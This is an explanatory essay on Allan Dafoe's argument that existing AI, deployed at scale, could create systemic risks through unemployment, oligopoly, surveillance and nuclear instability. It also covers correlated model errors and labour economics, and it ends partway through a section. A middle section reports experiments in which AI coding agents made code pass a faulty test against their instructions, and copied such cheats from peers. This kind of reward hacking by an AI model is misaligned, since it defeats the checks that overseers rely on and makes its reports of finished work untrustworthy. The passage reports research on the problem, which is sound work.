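# Systemic Risks from Scaling Up Existing AI, Without Superintelligence

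## What is the claim that today's AI could be dangerous just by being scaled up?

Systemic risk from scaled-up AI is the possibility that artificial intelligence (AI) no more intelligent than today's systems could do extreme, society-wide harm once governments and companies run it on enough data, in enough places and with enough computing power. This differs from the better-known worry about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans in practically every field.

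Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who then directed the Center for the Governance of AI at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, put the idea as a thought experiment. He described it in *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), an interview for the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation. Dafoe asked listeners to suppose that algorithmic progress stops, so researchers find no better ways of building AI. Moore's law, the long trend of engineers fitting more transistors on a chip, stops too. People can still collect more data, install more sensors and put more computing capacity to work. Capacity can grow without Moore's law because engineers can keep making more of the same chips.

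Dafoe froze the AI and let the rest of the world carry on. Engineers still launch satellites and build drones, and firms still buy software that existed in 2017 but that they had not got round to installing. (Whether the AI would really get no cleverer is a harder question, since a model trained on more data with more computing power is usually a more capable one.) Even under these restrictions, he saw four channels through which "extreme systemic risks" could emerge:

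- Applying existing AI across industry could sharply raise unemployment and inequality.
- AI services may tend towards a global oligopoly, a market with only a handful of sellers. One more customer costs almost nothing to serve and supplies data that improves the product, so newcomers struggle to catch up, and governments may respond by protecting national champions, as they have in oil, cars and aircraft.
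- Sensors everywhere, with algorithms that recognise people by face or gait, could let a state watch everyone. Autonomous weapons could then let it use force without soldiers who might refuse to fire on a crowd.
- Analysis of satellite images and undersea sensor readings could reveal most of the submarines and mobile launchers that nuclear states rely on to survive a first strike. Hypersonic missiles, which leave leaders less time to decide whether to retaliate, would add to the instability.

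The written introduction by Wiblin and Harris separates surveillance from autonomous weapons and so has five entries, but the content is the same.

Dafoe presented all of these as possibilities. He called the first two channels plausible, introduced the third with "you can imagine" and the fourth with "it may be", and gave no probability or date for any of them. He was more explicit about the conditions in *Governing the AI Revolution*, a set of slides that includes advice for AI researchers. Mass displacement of workers follows if AI substitutes for labour instead of complementing it, and oligopoly follows if AI industries are natural global monopolies. He also warned against the common mistake of assuming that people who study a risk must think it probable, when they need only think that attention might reduce it. His list in the slides is longer than the one in the interview and includes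 military advantage and accidents in critical systems that depend on AI.

Dafoe's confidence varied. He told his interviewer, Robert Wiblin, that he did not think a full system for monitoring the public would be that hard to build. Wiblin thought the world more or less had one already, since people carry location trackers in their pockets. Wiblin then said that a repressive apparatus requires only a major state willing to build it. Dafoe agreed, but added that, at least in countries where the public has power, the public must also fail to defend itself.

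Scaling up today's AI requires some people to do it and others to let it happen. Dafoe gave a general reason to expect that they will in a later interview with 80,000 Hours. He said that technology only opens a door, and that military and economic competition forces societies through it. His example was Japan, whose Tokugawa rulers gave up firearms for some two centuries, until American steamships arrived in 1853 and made that choice impossible to sustain. If he is right, a government that dislikes automated surveillance or autonomous weapons may still adopt them because a rival has.

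### What the argument was for

Dafoe offered the thought experiment when Wiblin asked what he would say to people who think superintelligence is a long way off, and to people who think it may come soon but will turn out fine. He began with the first group, arguing that a society that cannot confidently rule out a large risk should devote some of its research and policy effort to it. Then he turned to existing AI.

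The sceptic has to concede much less to accept that second reply. Someone who thinks superintelligence is a century away can still worry about submarines that can no longer hide. The reply also applies to sceptics who expect superintelligence to be benign, though Dafoe did not say so explicitly. Their expectation gives them no reason to think that a face-recognition network will be benign in the hands of a secret police.

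Dafoe's argument drops the contested premise about future machines, but it relies instead on four separate claims about economics, politics and military technology, each of which could prove false on its own. AI might make most workers more valuable, for example, or submarines might stay hard to detect. A real freeze in AI progress would also give regulators more time. Dafoe himself said in the later interview with 80,000 Hours that it often takes some years to understand the impacts of a new technology and adapt to it. Regulators would have those years if AI stopped improving, but they don't have them while it keeps changing. The thought experiment shows that the argument can start without superintelligence, but it doesn't show how likely any of the four outcomes is.

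### Where superintelligence fits in

Dafoe made this argument while still taking the risk from superintelligence seriously. Two years earlier, he and the computer scientist Stuart Russell had defended that concern against its critics in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (Dafoe and Russell, 2016). They argued that the danger lies in deploying a process more intelligent than the humans who set its objectives, with results that may be unpredictable and irreversible. In the 2018 interview, right after describing his four channels, Dafoe added that superhuman AI was "not improbable". He cited a survey of AI researchers whose combined answers gave roughly a 10% chance that machines would outdo humans at every task within ten years, and a 30% chance within 25. He did not treat those numbers as authoritative, but he thought they were high enough to take seriously.

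*AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2018), a research agenda dated 27 August, describes four sources of catastrophic risk. Lie detection, social manipulation, autonomous weapons and ubiquitous sensors could make robust totalitarianism possible. AI could also lead to a great-power war, perhaps nuclear, if it gives an extreme advantage to whoever strikes first or speeds up a crisis beyond what humans can manage. Broadly superhuman AI that is not fully aligned with human values could lead to human extinction or some other permanent loss. Finally, competition could gradually erode values, as each actor gives up some of what it cares about to keep its wealth and power.

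The interview is about AI that has stopped improving, whereas the agenda is about "advanced AI", which Dafoe defined as substantially more capable than the systems of 2018. Both lists include repression and nuclear war. Unemployment and oligopoly, the other half of the interview's list, are not among the agenda's four sources of catastrophic risk, although Dafoe discussed both elsewhere in the document.

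In the agenda, Dafoe still wrote that politics could produce catastrophe even without human-level AI, for instance through great-power war or oppressive totalitarianism. In a footnote, he took the labour argument further than in the interview, writing that AI and related trends could, without any especially novel capability, displace enough workers to cause a political and economic crisis on the scale of the Great Depression. The support he quoted is thin, consisting only of the economist Lawrence Summers's suspicion that, on current trends, a third of men aged 25 to 54 might be out of work by the middle of the century.

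Dafoe's later writing puts the two concerns side by side. Dafoe (2020), in *AI Governance*, an essay on how researchers in the field can have an impact, gathered the four channels into a view of AI as a general-purpose technology, comparable to steam power or electricity. On this view even "mundane AI" could shift the basic conditions of economic, political and military life. Superintelligence, he argued, would be sufficient for an existential risk, a risk of extinction or of some other destruction of humanity's long-term potential, but it is not necessary for one. He regarded the two perspectives as compatible and wanted a broad portfolio of work on both. (Whether they compete for attention in practice is a separate dispute.)

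The 2020 essay also explains how such harm comes about better than the interview does. Dafoe called the risks structural, in contrast to accidents and deliberate misuse. The combustion engine led to urban sprawl, blitzkrieg warfare and climate change, and it is hard to blame any of these on one negligent engineer or one malicious driver. There was also no moment just before the damage when someone could have stepped in to prevent it. Much the same would be true if employers slowly stopped needing workers, or if each new sensor made the nuclear balance a little less secure.

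Dafoe's emphasis has changed since then. He moved the economic worries up in *AI Governance*, his chapter for *The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance*, where inequality, turbulence and authoritarianism make up the first of four clusters of risk and the control and alignment of AI come third. By the time of his second interview with 80,000 Hours, he was director of frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, and his team was studying the most capable general-purpose models. He still held that a narrow system could pose a catastrophic risk, but he expected general intelligence to prevail. He noted that the best language model for poetry is often also the best one for emails and for history, because lessons from one subject carry over to the others.

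### Which AI counts as "today's"?

That shift from specialised to general systems matters for what the thought experiment holds fixed. Narrow AI is built for one kind of task. A program that matches faces to passport photographs, for example, cannot translate a letter. General-purpose AI is a model that people can use for many different tasks. A large language model, which learns from vast amounts of text, can draft a contract, correct computer code and explain a poem. Superintelligence is still hypothetical. An example would be a single system that far outdid the best physicists, generals and negotiators at their own work, and nearly everyone else at theirs.

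Compute is the computing capacity that people use to train or run AI models. For example, AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, used days of compute to learn by playing against itself, and far less to play a game after training.

Dafoe used the term "systemic risks" in the interview without defining it. A systemic risk is the risk that a whole system that society depends on will fail or suffer lasting damage, beyond the sum of separate harms. If faulty face matches send a thousand innocent people to jail, those are a thousand separate harms. But if cameras cover a country so thoroughly that nobody dares to organise an opposition, the country has lost its means of correcting its rulers, and a count of wrongful arrests would not include that loss.

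"Today's AI" can mean two different things, and the claim changes with the meaning. In the interview that Wiblin and Harris published, Dafoe said that his four problems arise "mostly with 2017 AI". He wrote in his research agenda that AI systems were then approaching or passing human performance at translating, sorting images, recognising faces and driving cars, but failed at Winograd schemas, short puzzles that require common sense to tell what a pronoun refers to. He was early on cars, since years later, in the second interview, he was still describing a ride in a driverless taxi as something new. Each trained system solved its own problem well but could not generalise as broadly as a human can.

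"Today's AI" can also mean AI as of December 2026. General-purpose models now complete software tasks that take skilled people a day or more. If AI stopped improving now, it would be well short of superintelligence, but the systems available to copy and spread would be far more capable than those Dafoe had in mind.

The 2017 reading is bolder and harder to support, because on that reading weaker systems must be able to do the same damage. A bank replacing its clerks with a language model in 2026 is very little evidence of what the AI of 2017 could have done to employment. But if a police force follows people through a city with face recognition of a kind already on sale in 2017, that supports Dafoe's original claim. Both cases support the 2026 reading, which is easier to believe but less surprising and less distinct from the ordinary worry that powerful AI is dangerous.

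Nobody has tested either reading of the claim, because AI kept advancing after 2017. Algorithms and chips improved while data and the number of users grew, so a harm that appears in 2026 supports the original claim only to the extent that the older methods, used more widely, could also have caused it.

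## How can the same AI become more dangerous when it gets more data, sensors and computing power?

The main objection to Dafoe's thought experiment is that scaling AI up usually changes it. The best example comes from 2017, the year he took as his baseline. *Attention Is All You Need*, published that June by Ashish Vaswani and colleagues, most of them at Google, introduced the transformer, a neural network design in which the model weighs each word of a text against the others. They tested it mainly on translation. Other researchers later trained transformers on far more text with far more compute, which helped produce the large language models that now draft contracts and write software. Freezing AI at the end of 2017 while letting data and compute grow would therefore have left much more room for change than it seems.

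The objection is persuasive because people use "scaling" for two different activities. Scaling training means using more data and compute to build a model, which usually makes the model more capable. Scaling deployment means running an existing model more often, on more data and in more places, without improving it. A police force scales training when it trains a new face-recognition model on ten times as many photographs. It scales deployment when it connects its old model to ten times as many cameras, which makes the model no better at recognising faces. Dafoe's thought experiment allows both kinds of scaling, but the AI stays the same only when deployment alone is scaled.

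### How much of AI's progress came from scale?

If nearly all recent progress came from new methods, a freeze on methods would come close to freezing AI, and the objection would lose most of its force. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated the shares. They combined 1,324 test scores from 179 models into a single scale of capability, on which OpenAI's GPT-4 of March 2023 has 1.60 and its GPT-5 has 2.65. The most capable models gained about 0.55 units a year. To see how much of that came from compute, they used the formula

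C = k log F + b

where C is a model's capability and F is the number of arithmetic operations that its developers spent on training it. The constant k measures how much extra compute helps, and b covers everything else that makes one model better than another. Meta had built larger and smaller versions of its LLaMA models with the same recipe, so Ho and colleagues could estimate k from those, at about 0.17. They then found that b had risen by about 0.3 units a year among the leading models.

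On this estimate, slightly more than half of the yearly gain would have happened even if developers had never increased their training compute. That share is very uncertain, because the plausible range for b runs from 0.1 to 0.5 units a year, or from under a fifth to about nine-tenths of the total gain.

Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, less than outsiders had assumed. One of the methods he credited is reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and gets feedback on its answers. But Anthropic didn't publish how much each technique contributed, according to a report in the Taiwanese newspaper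 自由時報, *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026), so outsiders can't check his judgement against numbers.

In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), Epoch AI found strong signs of acceleration in three of four measures of capability. It attributed this to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. These models were a new method as well as a new use of compute, so a freeze on new ideas in early 2024 would have excluded them.

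The word "algorithms" also covers more than it seems to. In the formula above, b includes better training data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tried to separate the two by training small models on combinations of public methods and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. The newer data cut the compute needed for a given score twelvefold, and the newer model designs cut it only 3.7-fold. Dafoe's freeze allows more data, so it would let in some of that twelvefold gain. But the gain also came from cleverer filtering of web pages, which looks more like a new idea. (The models were tiny, with at most 10^19 operations of training, and Patel and Han suspect that careful filtering matters less for large ones.)

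Patel and Han also think that better designs helped mainly by making large amounts of compute usable. When developers make a training run bigger, memory runs out and the calculations can become unstable. Davidson (2026) points out in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many methods help only in large runs. A new method and a bigger computer can then produce a gain together that neither could alone, and there is no correct way to assign each a percentage of it.

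AI has improved since 2017 through new ideas as well as more chips, but more computing power would still improve it if researchers ran out of ideas. By the formula that Ho and colleagues fitted, ten times as much training compute adds about 0.39 units of capability, or about eight months of progress at the pace they measured.

This leaves two versions of the thought experiment. In the first, researchers stop finding new methods but developers keep training bigger models. This is easy to imagine, but the AI improves, so any harm it then does may be due to its greater capability. In the second, the models stay fixed and people only run them more. The objection doesn't apply to this version, which is also more interesting because any extra danger must come from how many copies are running and what people have connected them to.

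Keeping the model fixed may not quite keep its performance fixed, because a model can often do better when its owner lets it compute for longer on each question. Ho and colleagues list this among the reasons why test scores may not match performance in use. A strict version would therefore also hold the compute per decision constant and let only the number of decisions grow.

### Cheap decisions and shared errors

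Wider deployment first lowers the average cost of a decision. Suppose a model costs $10 million to build and a tenth of a cent each time it runs (the figures are invented). If its owner uses it for a million decisions, each costs about $10. At ten billion decisions, each costs a fifth of a cent. Human labour doesn't get cheaper in this way, since the thousandth inspector wants roughly the same wage as the first. The falling average cost is one source of increasing returns, which favour the largest sellers, but it also changes what an institution chooses to do. When each check is expensive, a tax office or a police force checks the people it has some reason to suspect. That expense limits how many people it checks even where no law does, and once a check costs almost nothing, it can check everyone.

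AI does not create a systemic risk just by becoming cheaper to use. A bank that automates its lending will wrongly refuse some creditworthy customers, and more of them as it handles more applications. But if other banks make different mistakes, most of those customers can borrow elsewhere. The harm grows in proportion to the number of decisions, and the credit system keeps working.

That changes when the banks all make the same mistake. Algorithmic monoculture means that many organisations rely on the same or similar models, so their errors coincide. If a hundred firms each have a 1% chance that their model fails badly in a given year, an average of one firm a year will have such a failure, whether or not the firms share models. The table compares a separate, independent model for every firm with ten models that serve ten firms each, and with one model that serves them all.

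| Models in use | Average failures a year | No firm fails | Ten or more fail | All hundred fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 independent models | 1 | 37% | about 1 in 13 million | 1 in 10^200 |
| 10 models, ten firms each | 1 | 90% | 9.6% | 1 in 10^20 |
| 1 shared model | 1 | 99% | 1% | 1% |

If firms use independent models, ten or more fail together less than once in ten million years, but if they all share one model, the whole industry fails about once a century. In the other 99 years no firm fails under the shared model, whereas with independent models at least one firm fails in most years. A regulator who judged by recent experience would therefore prefer the shared model, because it would look safer.

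A hundred simultaneous failures are usually more than a hundred times as bad as one, because customers of a failed firm normally turn to its competitors, and here the competitors have failed too. If harm grew only in proportion to the number of failures, the two arrangements would be equally harmful on average. If it instead grows with the square of that number, the expected harm from the shared model is about fifty times as high.

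The middle row shows that partial diversity, with ten suppliers instead of one, makes it more likely that ten firms will fail at once but practically impossible that the whole industry will. Which arrangement is preferable depends on whether society can cope with losing ten firms at once.

The example also assumes that every model is equally reliable, but a shared model may well be more reliable, because a hundred firms can jointly pay for much more testing than any one of them could. If the extra testing cut the yearly chance of failure to 0.1%, the average number of failures would fall tenfold. But all hundred firms would still fail together about once in a thousand years, far more often than if they used independent models.

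In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed that a monoculture can do harm without any breakdown. They modelled two firms that hire from the same pool of applicants. Each firm ranks the applicants using either its own human evaluator or a shared algorithm that is more accurate than either human. The firms then take turns, in random order, to hire the best applicant left on their lists. If both use the algorithm, the firm that goes second works from the same list, with the same mistakes, instead of getting a fresh opinion from its own evaluator.

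Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, under fairly general assumptions about how rankings go wrong, the algorithm can be the better choice for each firm whatever the other does, even though the two firms together would hire better people if both used humans. They compared this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road makes every driver's journey slower. The result depends on the algorithm being only somewhat better than the humans, since both firms gain by sharing one that is accurate enough. The proof shows that competition can push firms into a monoculture that leaves them worse off, but not how often this happens.

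### Do real models make the same errors?

The errors of real models are neither fully independent nor identical. *Ecosystem-Level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups et al., 2023) examined commercial systems that classify text, images and speech. Across 11 datasets, every system on the market got some of the same inputs wrong, and this happened more often than it would have if their errors had been unrelated. When companies improved their own systems, they rarely fixed these shared errors. Switching to another supplier may therefore not help a person with an unusual voice, for example.

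Elliot Kim and colleagues studied more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of test results, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a four-option question, two models picking at random among the three wrong answers would agree a third of the time. Models from the same developer, or with the same architecture, tended to make more similar errors. But the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they had different developers and architectures.

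Some of this agreement is harmless. Some wrong answers are easy for anyone to choose, and if the answer key is wrong, good models will agree on the right answer and be marked wrong. A shared error on a multiple-choice test is also very different from a hundred firms failing in the same week. Still, a regulator can't assume that ten suppliers provide ten independent models, and the findings of Kim and colleagues suggest that better models may make the problem worse.

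### Links that leave no time for correction

People can often repair even a shared error if they notice it early. Whether they do depends on how closely the affected systems are connected and how fast they act. Suppose that every failure causes two more one step later. After ten steps a single fault has become more than a thousand. If a step takes a day, engineers have over a week to find the cause, but if it takes a second they have ten seconds, and nobody will be at their desk in time. (In the Flash Crash of May 2010, automated trading helped send American share prices down and back up within minutes.)

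*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) describes how this risk might arise in an electricity network where many AI agents, programs that pursue tasks with little human direction, trade and manage power. The agents might all react to the same price signal and make the market volatile, and a mistake could black out a large area. The paper constructs these scenarios but does not measure how likely they are.

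In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), Sumer Vaid of Harvard Business School tested whether AI agents copy cheating from one another. The study included 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, and its design and predictions were recorded beforehand. Each agent got a programming problem in which one of the tests contained a wrong answer, so correct code would fail it. The instructions forbade agents to bypass the tests or tailor their code to them, and told them to stop and explain if the task was impossible. An agent counted as cheating if it made its code pass the faulty test anyway.

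Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 and 16 and let them read a file of their teammates' code from the previous round, with each piece labelled accepted or rejected. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat in the file, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

Copying explains only part of the cheating, because a third of the team agents cheated in the first round, when the file was still empty. Vaid traced the first-round cheating to one sentence in the team's instructions, which told the agents that code passing the visible tests would count as accepted. Of 68 agents that worked alone but read that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that did not read it.

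Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each network had one planted cheater and 64 planted honest agents. Every agent could see the latest code of six neighbours, this time without labels. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

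Adding agents did little by itself to increase cheating. When agents had an empty file and no sentence about acceptance, none of 155 cheated in teams of seven, and 2 of 159 cheated in teams of 256. Agents cheated more because they could see each other's cheats. In this case, a larger deployment becomes dangerous more through the connections between its agents than through its size.

Rejecting a cheat did not always stop agents from copying it. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the file still copied it. Warnings from honest agents worked better if they came early. After a warning, 20% of agents copied a cheat that carried no label, but 82% copied one that the system had already accepted.

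These results come with large qualifications. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem that an agent could pass only by cheating. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rules, so that outbreak ended with the task. (Within a single conversation the habit did persist, with 70% of agents who had seen an accepted cheat cheating again on a new problem, against 32% of agents who had started with an empty file.)

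Fourteen of the 17 experiments, including the network experiment, used a single OpenAI model, and the choice of model mattered a lot. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. A network with several kinds of model might therefore have slowed the spread, though Vaid did not test one. But Vaid cites another 2026 study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so the ranking gives no developer much reassurance.

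### Risks without a culprit

It is hard to say who is at fault when cheating spreads like this. Dafoe's distinction between structural risks and accidents or misuse fits such cases. He and Remco Zwetsloot set it out in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, a 2019 essay for the website Lawfare. An accident happens when an AI system behaves in a way its makers or users did not intend. Misuse means somebody uses the system to do harm. Structural risk arises when AI changes the circumstances in which people, firms and states make choices.

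In lending, if a bug makes a bank's credit model turn down everyone born in March, that is an accident. If a fraudster uses AI to forge pay slips, that is misuse. The risk is systemic if every bank, for good reasons, buys the most accurate credit model on the market. In the next downturn, they would all stop lending to the same businesses in the same week. A better engineer or a stricter fraud department at any one bank would not have prevented it.

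Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that talk of accidents and misuse directs attention to the last step before the harm. They also argued that circumstances and accidents influence each other. Their example was the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Competition had made that accident more likely, because Uber's engineers had switched off an emergency braking system that they feared would be too sensitive and make the car look bad beside its competitors.

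The weakness of the structural category is its breadth, since every accident has some background. The category is most useful when one can name a circumstance and say what would change if it were different, as one can in Vaid's experiments. The first cheat was an accident in Zwetsloot and Dafoe's sense, and the rule that automatically accepted any code that passed the tests was part of the structure. Adding one line, which said that an audit had reversed the acceptance, cut copying from 96% to 68%.

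Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, divide the subject differently. They keep misuse but replace accidents with misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its makers did not want. Their third category is systemic risk, which emerges as society comes to depend on AI, without any single actor intending it. This category includes mass unemployment and the concentration of power, so it overlaps heavily with Dafoe's list. They add that most real cases will mix the categories.

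Structural risk describes how a harm comes about, whereas systemic risk describes what gets damaged. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, drew on the study of financial crises to say when a risk deserves the second name. They look at how much of a system the harm reaches, whether it exceeds the sum of individual losses, whether it may be irreversible (as when people lose the ability to take part in decisions) and whether it can cascade in ways that nobody can fully predict. They then distinguish four levels at which AI can produce such a risk:

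- A single model becomes so widely used that its faults appear everywhere at once. If a leading language model is biased, the bias can reach hiring, lending and content moderation together.
- Several models fail in step, because their developers used similar data or designs. Trading systems from different firms might all sell in the same moment of stress.
- A company builds AI into a large online platform, where its output feeds back into what people see and do. Hacker and colleagues cite the chatbot Grok, which produced sexual images of people without their consent at scale on the social network X.
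- A court, police force or financial institution builds AI into its procedures. A system that predicts crime from old arrest records can keep sending officers to the same districts, and their arrests then seem to confirm the prediction.

None of the four requires a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its time. Hacker and colleagues therefore criticise the European Union's AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model has the "high-impact capabilities" associated with systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it. Because this threshold measures scaled training, it can exclude a small model deep inside critical infrastructure and include a large one that hardly anybody uses. They think the EU's Digital Services Act does better because it identifies online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, which comes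 much closer to measuring deployment. The number of users is still a rough measure, because a model that controls a power station may have very few.

### When more scale helps less, or makes things safer

More data, sensors and computing power do not always make an AI more dangerous. In Ho and colleagues' formula, capability rises with the logarithm of compute, so each further gain of 0.39 units requires ten times as much compute as the one before. Data may also run short. Patel and Han note that people aren't generating another internet and that developers can only filter the existing one so many times. They did not test whether AI-written text could fill the gap, but said they had no particular reason to think it couldn't.

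Extra sensors have diminishing returns too. Suppose n sensors measure the same thing, each with error variance σ², and the errors of any two have correlation ρ. The variance of their average is then

σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

If the errors are independent, their correlation ρ is zero and a hundred sensors reduce the typical error to a tenth. If ρ is 0.25, a hundred sensors reduce it only to about half, and a million more would hardly help. Shared errors therefore limit how much more a government can see by buying cameras of the same kind, which all fail in the same fog, and how much safety anyone can gain by adding more of the same check.

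Adding more systems can make a decision much safer, though, if their errors are independent. When three independent models are each wrong 10% of the time, their majority vote is wrong only 2.8% of the time, compared with 10% for three copies of one model that always err together. Additional warnings can help in a similar way. In one of Vaid's experiments, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat when nobody objected, 12 when one honest agent posted a warning, and 2 when two did.

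The maker of a shared model can correct a fault for all its users at once, but an update can also introduce a new fault for all of them. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty software update, which crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers by Microsoft's estimate. CrowdStrike withdrew the update in little more than an hour, but many computers that had already crashed needed repair by hand.

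## Can existing AI cause mass unemployment or much greater inequality?

Labour was the first of Dafoe's four channels, and the harm he described depends on whether AI substitutes for workers more than it complements them. Most useful machines do both. The spreadsheet, for example, took over hours of a bookkeeper's arithmetic but also made the bookkeeper's judgement more valuable.

### When does automation reduce the demand for workers?

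In papers such as *Automation and New Tasks* (2019), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo model the economy as a collection of tasks instead of jobs. An accountant's job, for example, includes entering invoices, looking for errors and explaining the results to a client. Employers give each task to people or machines, whichever is cheaper. Labour displacement, in which machines take over tasks that people were paid to do, by itself lowers the demand for labour. But cheaper production also makes society richer, and customers spend part of the savings on things that people still make. Technology can also create new tasks for people, as computers did for database administrators.

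In the simplest version of the model, each task takes a fixed share of all spending, and

total wages = s × Y

where Y is the economy's output and s is the share of it that goes to labour. Automation lowers s and raises Y, while new tasks raise s again. Displacement wins if s falls by a larger proportion than Y rises.

Suppose that people do tasks worth 60% of output and AI takes over a tenth of those, so their share, s, falls to 54%. (The figures are invented, and the numbers of workers and machines stay fixed.) Output must grow by about 11% to keep total wages unchanged. If AI does the work for 20% less than people cost, output grows by only about 1% and total wages fall by about 9%. To keep total wages from falling, AI would have to do the work for less than a sixth of what people cost. At a twentieth of the cost, total wages would rise by about 7%.

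AI can therefore be worse for workers when it is mediocre, which makes Dafoe's claim about existing AI more plausible than it first seems. Acemoglu and Restrepo call machines that are just good enough to replace people "so-so technologies", such as self-checkout tills. But some of today's AI is far cheaper than the people it replaces. *Payrolls to Prompts* (2026), a study of spending by individual firms, found that those replacing labour with AI cut the cost of the work by a factor of 20 to 25. Firms presumably started with the tasks where they had most to save, so they would save less on the average task. The study also notes that total demand for labour could still rise, for example if firms need more people to install and maintain AI systems.

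New tasks are harder to predict, but they have mattered a great deal. David Autor and colleagues estimated that about 60% of American workers in 2018 had kinds of jobs that did not exist in 1940. A freeze in AI progress would help workers because AI could take over only the tasks it can already do, while people went on finding others that it can't. If AI keeps improving, it may take over new tasks almost as soon as they appear.

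Lower demand for labour does not necessarily cause unemployment. If wages can fall and people can change occupation, pay falls in the model but everyone stays employed. Mass unemployment requires a further obstacle, such as wages that don't fall or workers who can't change occupation, like a fifty-year-old translator who cannot retrain as an electrician.

### How large could the effect be?

*The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025) estimates the productivity gains in the model using a version of Hulten's theorem, by which the economy's overall gain is roughly the share of tasks affected times the average cost saving on each. If tasks that make up 5% of all costs become 10% cheaper, the economy gains about 0.5%.

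He took the share of tasks exposed to AI, 19.9%, from ratings of which tasks language models could speed up. A study of computer vision suggested that firms would find it profitable to automate only 23% of such tasks within ten years, or 4.6% of all tasks. Experiments with writers and customer service staff suggested an average labour saving of 27%, and labour made up about 57% of the cost. Multiplying 4.6% by 27% and 57% gives a gain of about 0.7% over ten years, close to the published paper's upper limit of 0.66%.

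*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) repeats the calculation with a projection from experiments in which consultants, data analysts and managers worked with newer models. It replaces the 27% with 175.1% and leaves out the 23%, so it counts every exposed task. The gain rises to about 20%. The table shows how much of the increase comes from each change.

| Version | Tasks exposed | Share profitable to automate | Saving on labour | Labour's share of cost | Gain over ten years |
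|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original estimate | 19.9% | 23% | 27% | 57% | 0.7% |
| Newer models, all exposed tasks | 19.9% | 100% | 175.1% | 57% | 19.9% |
| Newer models, profitable tasks only | 19.9% | 23% | 175.1% | 57% | 4.6% |
| The same, with the gain converted to a saving | 19.9% | 23% | 64% | 57% | 1.7% |
| Twice the exposure, half of it profitable | 40% | 50% | 64% | 57% | 7.3% |

The fourth row is needed because a cost saving cannot exceed 100%. If 175.1% means that a worker produces 2.75 times as much per hour, each piece of work takes 64% less labour. The last row is a guess at what 2026 models could do, since the exposure ratings date from GPT-4's time and models have improved a great deal since. A gain of 7.3% over ten years would be ten times Acemoglu's estimate, but it would add only about 0.7% a year to growth.

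A small productivity gain can leave workers worse off if AI also displaces them. If AI completely replaced people in the 4.6% of tasks in the original estimate, labour would lose 4.6% of its share of income, output would grow by 0.7%, and total wages would fall by about 4%. That is an upper limit, since AI would only assist people in many of these tasks. So even on a sceptic's figures, existing AI could hurt workers, though far less than the Great Depression did.

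*Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects that the calculation leaves out the most important ways AI could raise productivity, above all through research. If AI made more fields of science depend on computing power, that alone might double productivity growth. Another weakness is that the calculation fixes the share of tasks AI can do. In *GATE* (2025), a model of AI's effects on the economy, AI can do more tasks each time compute multiplies, until it can do all of them. GATE treats better algorithms as extra compute, so freezing the algorithms would slow this process but not stop it. But GATE assumes that AI eventually automates every task, and its authors chose the curve relating compute to automation partly because it is simple.

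### What has happened to jobs so far?

Forecasts of mass job loss are older than large language models. In *The Future of Employment* (2013), Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University estimated that 47% of American workers were in occupations at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. With help from machine learning researchers, they judged whether 70 occupations could be automated. They then trained a statistical model on those judgements to estimate the risk for 702 occupations, based on how much dexterity, creativity and social skill each required.

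Thirteen years later, those jobs had not disappeared. US unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026), and employers had roughly 20 million more people on their payrolls than in 2013. Frey and Osborne had estimated what machines could technically do, not what the unemployment rate would be. Still, their estimate was probably too high because they rated whole occupations. Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn looked instead at the tasks individual workers reported doing, and put only about 9% of American jobs at high risk. Frey and Osborne also gave graphic designers less than a one-in-ten chance of automation because they thought creative work would be hard for machines. Economists at Goldman Sachs now think AI is reducing employment in fields including graphic design.

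Unemployment can be low while some groups are doing badly. The best-documented case is young office workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used records from the payroll company ADP to follow the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. It sorted occupations into five equal groups by exposure, meaning how much of the work a language model could do or speed up.

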